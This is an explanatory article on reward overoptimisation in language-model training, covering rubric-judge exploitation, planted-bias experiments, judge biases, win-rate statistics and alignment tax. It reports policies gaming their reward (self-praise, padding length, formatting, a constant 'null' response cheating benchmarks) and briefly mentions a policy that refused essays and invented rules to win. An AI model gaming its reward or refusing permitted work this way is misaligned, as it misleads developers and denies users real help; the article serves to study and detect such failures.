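In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score fell by about three points after its peak near step 240, while the proxy kept rising. In science, the gold score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. The reward on the training prompts averaged 98% in medicine and 95% in science over the last 200 steps, so a developer watching only that reward would have missed both declines.

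The gold score also declined in both fields in the runs with models of 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. It fell by 4 to 5 points in medicine and by 16 to 22 in science, measured from its peak to its average over the last 200 steps. Each peak is the highest of about 30 noisy scores, which exaggerates the fall, but this is very unlikely to account for 16 points.

The proxy's mistakes were almost all in the policy's favour. At step 600, GPT-4o mini accepted 41.5% of all medical criteria when Sonnet rejected them, and rejected only 2.5% when Sonnet accepted them. In science the figures were 43.4% and 0.1%. A careless judge would make both kinds of mistake, but training reinforces only those that raise the reward.

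### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues thought that a fixed rubric makes exploitation easy because a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward at every step. Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random subset of the criteria at each step, usually 30% or 50% of them, but always keeps at least three. It scores all 16 responses to a prompt on the same criteria because GRPO compares their scores with one another. Evaluation still uses the full rubric.

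Suppose two responses each score 4 points above their group's average, one with its whole lead on a single criterion and the other with a 1-point lead on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for a response that depends on one criterion than for one that is better on several. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

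The results for the 8-billion-parameter policy were:

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine: peak gold | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak gold | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks barely changed, so a developer who already keeps the best checkpoint gains almost nothing from dropout in medicine and about two points in science. Dropout helps developers more if they can't measure the gold score often enough to find the peak.

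Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. In the main comparisons it raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the field and model size.

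Most of these differences rest on one run per setting. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with ordinary dropout at 50%. Its late gold scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so there was a gain of three points in one run and none in the other. The comparison with Block Dropout is just as uncertain, since Block Dropout was ahead by 2.8 points in the later pair of runs and behind by 1.1 in the earlier pair. The medical gains are no larger than this variation between runs. The gains of six and seven points in science are more convincing, though nobody has repeated those runs.

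### Judge errors and incomplete rubrics

A gold score can fall because the training judge applies the rubric badly or because the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these causes with two comparisons. In the first, the training judge and a stronger panel apply the same rubric to the same responses, so they can disagree only about whether a response meets the criteria. In the second, the panel judges responses with and without the rubric, so the difference comes from what the panel is asked to assess.

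They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either GPT-4o mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and measured judge error as the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

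A rising share doesn't have to mean that the policy is exploiting the judge more often. As the policy runs out of criteria that it can genuinely satisfy, mistakes make up more of the new credits even if their number stays the same. The stronger evidence comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, which Mahmoud and colleagues graded with GPT-4.1:

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
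|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its improvement by step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues report a 25% loss, but their scores give 19%.) The policy showed no clear decline with the stronger judge. The two judges made similar kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, but GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many.

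In the second comparison, for the run with the stronger judge, the panel members judged medical answers without the rubric and preferred the starting model on most prompts, although they had preferred the trained policy when using the rubric. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 2.9 for conciseness and 1.0 for overall quality.

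The rubrics are a plausible reason for this. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 9%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As answers to a prompt met more of the inclusion criteria, they tended to contain more claims and more incorrect ones, but the proportion of incorrect claims did not rise. This suggests that the answers contained more errors because they made more claims. The link between inclusion criteria and errors is only a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by training a policy on a rebalanced rubric.

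The instructions for judging without a rubric also favoured the starting model's shorter answers. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which is a reasonable standard for medical advice. The result was also weaker on HealthBench prompts. Among prompts where the panel had a majority preference both with and without the rubric, the judges without it chose the starting model 57% of the time, compared with 82% on the original prompts.

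### A reward for legal style

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used a more extreme proxy. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded only the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response, regardless of whether the answer was correct. The gold judgement was the known answer to each question. Over 476 steps, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%.

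Most of the fall came from missing answers. The prompt asked the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses that did so dropped from 90% to 11%. The length reward increased up to about 308 words, more than fits in the 256-token limit, so the policy filled the available space and the answer was often cut off. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the policy also learned to avoid committing to an answer. A test with a higher token limit would help to settle this. About 35 responses did give an answer, and 66% of them were correct, but they are too few to show whether the policy's legal reasoning had improved or deteriorated.

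Accuracy showed no initial rise in this run. On a separate held-out set of only 84 questions, the policy answered 42 correctly at step 15, 37 at step 30 and 28 at step 45. The difference between the first two scores could easily be due to chance, and the experiment used only one random seed. It shows how badly a careless reward can fail, but provides little evidence about rewards designed to measure quality.

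The choice of gold score almost hid the failure. During training, Sahoo and Shenk logged a "true reward" of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. On the 320 test questions, that score would have fallen only from 0.10 to 0.03, because random guessing and never answering both average zero. The collapse was obvious in accuracy, which counts a missing answer as a failure.

### Planted biases

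In most of these runs, researchers had to infer what the policy was exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built a known flaw into the reward. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to a judge's normal rubric score whenever a response has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. A self-praising answer with a normal score of 0.3 therefore gets 0.8, more than an answer that scores 0.7 without self-praise. The total is the proxy reward, and the score without the bonus is the gold reward.

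They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical prompts with four planted biases, which favoured certain words, a format, a blessing or self-praise. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and the clean score levelled off or fell while the proxy kept rising. This began between steps 68 and 478. Within each set of prompts, the policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the favoured feature had been more common among good answers than bad ones early in training. Six runs are only suggestive, but the pattern makes sense because training on quality would reinforce such a feature before the bonus had much effect.

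The clean score is part of the reward, and the same model supplied both parts, so it is not a held-out judgement. The damage looks more mixed on separate benchmarks. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, while those that exploited favoured words and blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2 respectively. These two still improved on the starting model, but by less than the policy trained without a planted bias.

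### Runs without a decline

The two remaining CHERRL runs showed no exploitation. One rewarded blessings in instruction-following tasks, and the other rewarded a particular format in medical answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced such responses too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them, and that exploitation might have appeared with more training.

IPO with the 6.9-billion-parameter model is another exception. Rafailov and colleagues saw little or no decline, but the policy also stayed closer to the starting model than it did with the other methods. The loss may have prevented overoptimisation, or the policy may not have moved far enough for overoptimisation to occur. Training for longer, or with a smaller β, would help distinguish these explanations.

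The same uncertainty applies to the HealthBench scores under GPT-OSS-120B, which were nearly flat from step 300 to the last measurement at step 450. Step counts don't transfer between experiments, but a decline can start late. In CHERRL's instruction-following run with self-praise, exploitation began only at step 478, so an evaluation that ended at step 450 would not have detected it.

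## Win rates as a measure of quality

Several of the gold scores described so far are win rates. Stiennon and colleagues counted how often labellers preferred a policy's summary to the human-written one, and Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 make the same comparison for DPO policies. In general, the win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, human or model, prefers the policy's response to a fixed opponent's, with each tie counted as half a win:

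win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons.

If each tie counts as half a win, a policy with 240 wins, 100 ties and 160 losses has a win rate of 290/500, or 58%. Its opponent's win rate is then 42%, and a model compared with itself scores 50%. Excluding ties would raise the policy's win rate to 240/400, or 60%.

Some judges give a probability instead of a verdict. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) sets out to improve AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with its own. AlpacaEval's win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo assigns to preferring the evaluated model's response, so a near-tie at 0.55 counts as 0.55 of a win.

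Ties, counted as half a win, pull the win rate toward 50%. If a policy wins 70% of the comparisons that have a winner, its win rate is 70% under a judge that never calls a tie and 62% under one that calls ties 40% of the time. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot responses, found that judge models differ widely in how often they call ties. A win rate is therefore easier to interpret when the tie rate is published with it.

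### Win rates, mean rewards and ratings

A win rate measures how often a policy's responses beat an opponent's, but not by how much. Suppose the opponent's responses all deserve 5 out of 10. A policy that scores 6 on 70% of prompts and 0 on the rest has a win rate of 70%, but its mean score is 4.2, lower than the opponent's. On medical questions, the responses that score 0 could matter more than all the narrow wins.

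The mean score reflects the size of each failure, but it needs a trustworthy numerical scale, which human labellers and reward models often lack. It is also more sensitive than the win rate to extreme errors. If a reward model wrongly adds 100 points to one response in 1,000, the mean rises by 0.1, which could be a large change on the reward model's scale. The same mistake can raise the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

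The choice of opponent can reverse a ranking even if the judge never makes a mistake. Compare a steady policy that scores 6 on every prompt with an uneven one that scores 9 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half:

| Policy | Mean score | Win rate against an opponent that always scores 5 | Win rate against an opponent that always scores 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| Uneven | 6 | 50% | 50% |

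The same policy looks better against a weak opponent than against a strong one. If the opponent already loses almost every comparison, the win rate has little room to rise when a later checkpoint improves.

Inconsistent judges add to this problem. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges compare three models' responses to the same prompts and looked for contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 Turbo contradicted itself on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the three models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on 21% to 23%. Averaging over all the prompts eliminated these cycles among 20 models, but the ranking still depended on which model the others were compared with.

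Xu and colleagues therefore compared every model with every other and fitted a rating to the results. They used the Bradley-Terry formula, with one score for each model rather than each response. An Elo rating expresses the same idea on another scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)].

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%. The new ranking agreed slightly better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between responses from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

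Ratings require many more comparisons than a win rate against one fixed opponent. On a leaderboard of 20 models, placing a new one takes 19 sets of comparisons instead of one, although Xu and colleagues reduced this to five by choosing opponents close to the new model's level. For checkpoints from a single run, a fixed opponent needs fewer comparisons and keeps the scale constant. Adding a second opponent of different strength would show whether the order of the checkpoints depends on the choice of opponent.

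### A protocol for comparing checkpoints

Evaluators should test every checkpoint on the same prompts, taken from outside the training data. They should also keep the opponent's responses the same, because generating new ones each time would add noise. The judge model's version and instructions need to be fixed too, because if a provider updates the model partway through a project, the win rate can change even though the policy has not.

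The judge should see each pair of responses in both orders, because some judges favour whichever response comes first. Choosing the order at random removes this advantage on average but adds noise. When Xu and colleagues had each pair judged once, in a random order, they found a few cycles between whole models that did not appear when they used both orders.

There are two common ways to combine the verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) keeps a verdict if both orders agree and otherwise records a tie. Xu and colleagues average the two results. If the judge picks a different winner each time, both methods give the policy 0.5. If the judge picks the policy in one order and calls a tie in the other, the first method gives 0.5 and the second 0.75.

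The judge should not know which model wrote a response. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added false labels to pairs of human-written answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Its explanations never mentioned the labels, so reading them would not have revealed the bias.

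Finally, the judge must meet the conditions for a gold judgement. In particular, the training reward should not have come from the judge or a closely related model.

### How many comparisons are enough

A win rate from a sample of prompts differs by chance from the rate over all prompts of that kind. Without ties, its standard error is

√[p × (1 − p)/n],

where p is the win rate and n the number of comparisons. For 500 comparisons near 50%, this is 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or 4.4 points either way, so an observed 53% is consistent with a policy no better than its opponent. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts give a margin of about 3.5 points.

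Detecting a small advantage takes a surprisingly large sample. With 2,400 comparisons the margin is 2 points, but a policy whose true win rate is 52% would still fail to show a significant advantage about half the time, because its observed rate is as likely to fall below 52% as above it. For an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, we need about 4,900:

| True win rate | Comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50% |
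|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Ties reduce the noise in a win rate. If a share t of the comparisons are ties and the rest divide evenly, the standard error is √[(1 − t)/(4n)]. With 40% ties, 500 comparisons give a margin of 3.4 points instead of 4.4. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, 500 prompts still count as 500 comparisons, since the two verdicts concern the same pair of responses.

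Comparing two checkpoints is harder than comparing one with the 50% mark, because both win rates are uncertain. If each checkpoint faced its own 500 prompts, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6.2 points. Using the same prompts for both reduces this margin, because some prompts are hard for both checkpoints and some are easy for both. If the two checkpoints' results have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the margin falls to 4.4 points. A two-point difference between neighbouring checkpoints on a 500-prompt test could therefore easily be due to chance.

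### Biases in judge models

A win rate's margin of error accounts only for the choice of prompts. If the judge consistently favours something other than quality, using more prompts will shrink the margin but won't correct the bias.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models from nine providers. To measure position bias, they showed each pair in both orders and calculated how far the share of wins for the response shown first was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Some recent models still had the problem. The difference was 8.3 points for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6.

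Judging each pair in both orders reveals position bias and largely removes it from the win rate. Repeating the comparison in the same order doesn't reveal it. Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts when they judged the same items repeatedly, yet both had position biases above 12 points. The drawback of using both orders is that a judge with a strong position bias produces many conflicting verdicts, which provide little information about either response.

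Biases toward length and style are harder to remove, because they follow the response into either position. Soumik measured them with pairs that had the same content, so that an unbiased judge should call a tie. One set paired a response with a version nearly three times as long. Another paired plain prose with text in markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and lists. A score of 1 in the table means that the judge always preferred the longer or formatted version, and −1 that it always preferred the other:

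| Judge | Preference for the longer response | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.10 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a mistake. Soumik had two human annotators compare 30 of the pairs, and they preferred the markdown version 57% of the time. Four of the five judges preferred it on 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that most of these judges give formatting far more weight than people do.

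Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias across ordinary pairs of responses. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and it was 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest preference for length in Soumik's test. The two tests measure different things, because in ordinary pairs the longer response may also be better or worse in other ways, which can hide a preference for padding. Soumik's test is more relevant to a trained policy, whose responses may get longer without getting better.

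Judges may also favour their own writing. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same set of responses against GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus 28.2%. But Mistral Large also gave the other models win rates 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, so favouritism probably explains only part of the 13-point difference in its own. All three judges ranked the models in the same order.

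The language of an answer can also affect win rates. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked judges to choose between an English answer and one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges leaned toward the English answer whether or not it was correct. A policy that drifts toward English during training could raise its win rate this way.

Biases toward length, format and language don't reliably cancel when we compare checkpoints, because training can change those features. If a policy starts using headings and lists halfway through a run, its win rate under most of these judges will probably jump at that point, even if the content has not improved.

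### Controlling for length

AlpacaEval's original win rate was very sensitive to response length. Dubois and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with itself, changing only the instruction about how much to write. Its win rate was 22.9% when they asked for concise answers and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the policy's responses were as long as the opponent's. It uses logistic regression, which adds up several influences and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. For each prompt,

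P(policy preferred) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

- **The model term** is the difference in overall strength between the policy and the opponent.
- **The length term** is φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference). The fitted number φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off for large inputs, so a very long response gains little more than a long one.
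- **The instruction term** allows for the fact that some prompts are harder for the opponent than others, and that policies differ in how much they benefit from this.

The formula is first fitted to the judge's verdicts. Its length term is then set to zero, and the resulting probabilities are averaged over all the prompts to give the length-controlled win rate.

For example, suppose a prompt has an instruction term of zero, a model term of −0.2 and φ equal to 0.8. If the policy's response is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61. The total is 0.41, which gives the policy a 60% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.2 and the chance is 45%, so the policy is favoured only because its response is longer.

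The corrected measure keeps the useful properties of a win rate, since a model still scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models still turns 60% into 40%. In the experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, the range between concise and detailed answers shrank to 41.9–51.6%. The correction lowered the score of a Mistral policy trained with DPO and sampled with best-of-16 from 34.9% to 30.0%, and raised that of an older version of GPT-4, which wrote shorter answers, from 23.6% to 38.1%.

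With length control, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues give a p-value of 0.07 for this improvement, so the evidence that length control brings the ranking closer to people's votes is only suggestive. Training papers now often report both raw and length-controlled win rates. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports both for a variant of DPO, which improved the length-controlled rate on two of the four models tested.

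Length control leaves several problems:

- **Useful length.** The regression learns φ by checking whether the policy does better on prompts where its responses are relatively long. If it writes more where it knows more, the correction removes some real quality along with the padding.
- **Deliberate shortening.** A developer can cut every weak response to a few characters, so that the regression blames the losses on length. This raised one model's score from 3.7% on the raw measure to 25.9% on the corrected one. Dubois and colleagues responded by limiting how large φ can become, which lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still well above the raw win rate.
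- **Other biases.** The formula has no term for markdown, lists or self-preference. Dubois and colleagues note that others could add such features, but each has to be identified first.
- **Undetected errors.** If the judge fails to notice a false claim, making the responses equal in length doesn't help.

### Correcting for judge errors

Another approach is to measure how often the judge is wrong and adjust the win rate accordingly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let q₁ be the share of true wins that the judge calls wins, and q₀ the share of true losses that it calls losses. Human preferences decide which wins and losses are true. The earlier formula for a judge with constant error rates then becomes

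observed win rate = q₁ × true rate + (1 − q₀) × (1 − true rate).

Solving it for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose that the judge gives a win rate of 62%, and that it correctly classifies 90% of true wins and 70% of true losses. The corrected win rate is (0.62 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.32/0.60, or about 53%. Most of the apparent advantage over 50% came from losses that the judge misclassified as wins. With these error rates, the judge overstates any true win rate below 75% and understates any above it.

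The correction also makes the estimate less certain. The error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of comparisons that both people and the judge have assessed. If n is the number of test comparisons, and the calibration set has m₁ true wins and m₀ true losses, Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

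where p is the observed rate and θ the corrected one. With 500 test comparisons and 100 calibration examples of each kind, the margin is about 11 points. The uncorrected result, 62% give or take 4, looked like a clear win. The corrected result, 53% give or take 11, doesn't tell us which model is better. Even an unlimited number of test comparisons would leave a margin of almost 9 points, because the uncertainty about the judge's error rates would remain.

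Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes for six older models, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. They calibrated on a random 10% of the votes, tested on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The correction reduced the average error for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to separate similar checkpoints.

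A developer who has human labels could also skip the judge and calculate the win rate directly from the labels. For all seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, this would have given a more precise estimate for the same number of labels. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 mini agreed with people more often, the corrected judge's estimate was more precise.

### Why training can break the correction

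The formula allows the true win rate to differ between the calibration set and the test, but the judge's error rates must be the same in both. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could violate this assumption.

The example above gives a reason to doubt it. The judge scored 30% of the policy's losses as wins but only 10% of its wins as losses, so it favoured the policy. If every pair appeared in both orders, position can't explain this, and the cause is probably a feature of the policy's responses, such as their length or formatting. Further training can strengthen that feature.

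Suppose the developer measures the error rates at an early checkpoint and continues training. The policy learns to write in a way that the judge likes, and the share of true losses that the judge recognises falls from 70% to 50%:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 53% | 45% |
| Win rate according to the judge | 62% | 68% |
| Corrected with the early error rates | 53% | 63% |

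The policy has become worse, but its win rate under the judge rises by 6 points, and the correction enlarges that gain to 10. Applying the same error rates to every checkpoint cannot change their order, because the formula only shifts and stretches the observed win rates. To correct the order, the developer needs new human labels for the late checkpoint's responses.

Measuring the error rates separately for short and long responses would help if length were the only feature that changed. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) extends this idea to many features. It treats a bias as a gap between the judge's confidence in an answer and the share of people who prefer it, within a group of comparisons such as those where one answer is longer. An algorithm then adjusts the judge's confidence to close these gaps in many groups at once. The algorithm learns this adjustment from human preferences,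 so the same problem arises if the labelled examples don't include the kind of text the late policy writes.

### Responses that win without answering

Automatic win rates can fail completely when someone deliberately exploits them. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt. This response had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, another automatic comparison benchmark, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where a judge grades conversations. The researchers designed the response without using the benchmarks' prompts, so keeping the prompts secret would not have prevented the exploit.

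Unlike the null model, which was built to cheat, most policies are trained to be helpful, but a policy can still find a trick by trial and error during training. The policy described earlier, which refused to write essays and invented rules against them, reached a high win rate through ordinary training against a judge.

Dubois and colleagues, who maintain AlpacaEval, describe a milder version of the problem. They did not control for length and style at first because people in their data showed similar biases. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models gained from these biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people. When they introduced length control, the largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with developers having optimised for length. They therefore changed the measure and added the limit on φ to guard against deliberate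 shortening. These changes closed some known loopholes, but the null model scored its 86.5% on the length-controlled version.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* calls for ways to detect cheating. Reading a sample of winning responses would expose the null model, but the paper warns that a language model could write cheating responses that are harder to notice.

### Agreement with human preferences

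On MT-Bench comparisons with human labels, the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, excluding pairs that people called ties. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The judges' values were 0.38 to 0.51. Correcting for chance can't alone explain the gap between these values and the 85% agreement, because 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 if two verdicts are equally common. A more likely reason is that the 85% leaves out ties while kappa includes them. Soumik counted ties as a third verdict, and the best judge agreed with people on 71% of 400 MT-Bench comparisons, with a kappa of 0.55. The two studies' results are therefore closer than they appear from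 the headline figures.

These rates should be compared with how often people agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people compared written arguments, and a judge model agreed with the majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time. This shows that 72% can be a respectable result on a subjective task. It doesn't show that the judge was better than a person, since a majority vote is less erratic than any one member's and so easier to agree with.

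We also can't tell from an agreement rate how far the win rate is off. Suppose a policy's true win rate is 60%, and two judges each agree with people on 80% of comparisons. One is right on 80% of wins and 80% of losses, which gives a measured win rate of 56%. The other is right on 95% of wins but only 57.5% of losses, which gives 74%. Reporting accuracy on wins and losses separately would reveal the difference.

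The rank correlations with Chatbot Arena, at 0.94 or higher, look more impressive, but they were measured on models from many developers, and those models vary much more than neighbouring checkpoints from one run. A judge can rank such models correctly and still fail to identify whether step 400 is better than step 300.

A judge's agreement on one kind of task also does not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among Norman and colleagues' judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise objectively correct answers. It was right on 66% of JudgeBench items, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 96%. A developer training a policy on mathematics or medicine therefore needs to check the judge on that subject, preferably with responses from late in the training run.

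## The alignment tax and how to measure it

A policy can win more comparisons after alignment training and still be worse at translation or arithmetic than before. The alignment tax measures such losses on a stated set of tests:

alignment tax = score before alignment training − score after it.

If a model's mathematics score falls from 70% to 66% after alignment training, the tax on that test is 4 points. If it rises to 71%, the tax is −1 point. When the training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, researchers often call the loss a safety tax.

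*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in a wider sense, counting the difficulty of implementing a safety method as part of its tax. The same reasoning would include extra computing costs and a later release. A method that doubles the training time but leaves every score unchanged has a tax only in this wider sense. Ouyang and colleagues explain that a high tax gives developers of very capable systems an incentive to leave them unaligned. The measurements below use the narrow sense.

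### Why a win rate can miss the loss

Suppose that 10 of the 500 prompts in a win-rate test involve arithmetic, and that training halves the policy's accuracy on them from 80% to 40%, so four more answers are wrong. A judge that doesn't check the arithmetic may miss all four. Even if the judge catches them and each error turns a win into a loss, the win rate falls by only 0.8 points, well within the margin of error.

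Some losses, such as worse calibration, can't be seen in any single response. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. If that share falls to 60%, each answer can still look reasonable, and only a test on many questions with known answers will reveal the change.

Evaluators therefore measure capabilities as well as the win rate. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024), for example, used SuperNI, a large collection of language tasks, to check whether policies trained for better preference scores could still follow other instructions. One comparison with the fine-tuned starting model showed a severe alignment tax.

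### Choosing the reference model

The "before" score can come from the pretrained model or from the fine-tuned model that alignment training started with. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) used the pretrained LLaMA-7B as its reference. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used the fine-tuned model, which isolates the effect of the last training stage.

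The choice of reference model can reverse the sign of the tax. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied s1.1-32B, which was built from an ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, by training it to reason at length before answering. On three reasoning tests, the chat model averaged 40.8%, the reasoning model 63.4%, and the reasoning model after one form of safety training 56.3%. The tax is 7.1 points measured against the reasoning model, but about −15.6 points measured against the chat model.

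Both figures are correct. The first measures the effect of safety training alone on the reasoning model. The second measures the combined effect of reasoning training and safety training, which still left the model ahead of the chat model. To judge an alignment run, developers need to compare its result with the model the run started from.

### Splitting a measured drop

A model can score lower without having lost an ability, because it may refuse harmless questions or give right answers in a form that the grader can't read. Sahoo and Shenk's legal policy was an extreme case, since most of its fall in accuracy came from missing final answers.

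Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly before alignment training and 600 afterwards. An evaluator looks at what happened to the original 700:

| Result after training | Questions |
|---|---|
| Still marked correct | 570 |
| Refused | 45 |
| Unreadable to the grader, but correct | 28 |
| Unreadable to the grader, and wrong | 7 |
| Readable and wrong | 50 |

The policy also gets 30 of the other 300 questions right for the first time. To keep the example simple, we assume that it refuses none of those 300 and the grader can read all its answers to them.

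The measured tax is 10 points. Refusals account for 4.5 points and unreadable correct answers for 2.8. The remaining 2.7 points are the net result of 57 new mistakes and 30 new correct answers, and are the best estimate of lost ability. With 87 changed answers, the 95% margin on this estimate is about 1.8 points either way.

The refusals need a further check, because the policy may still be able to answer those questions. The evaluator can ask them again, explaining that they come from an exam. Any that the policy then answers wrongly count as lost ability.

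Splitting the drop by cause helps a developer choose a remedy. A better grader recovers the 28 unreadable answers without training, and training on harmless requests may reduce the refusals. But refusals matter to users, so evaluators should report them as part of the tax even if the model's knowledge is intact.

### Early measurements

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) looked for both alignment "taxes" and "bonuses" by running the same tests with and without a prompt that encouraged the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. In one evaluation with models fine-tuned on code, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On LAMBADA, which tests word prediction, the prompt imposed a small tax that didn't depend much on model size.

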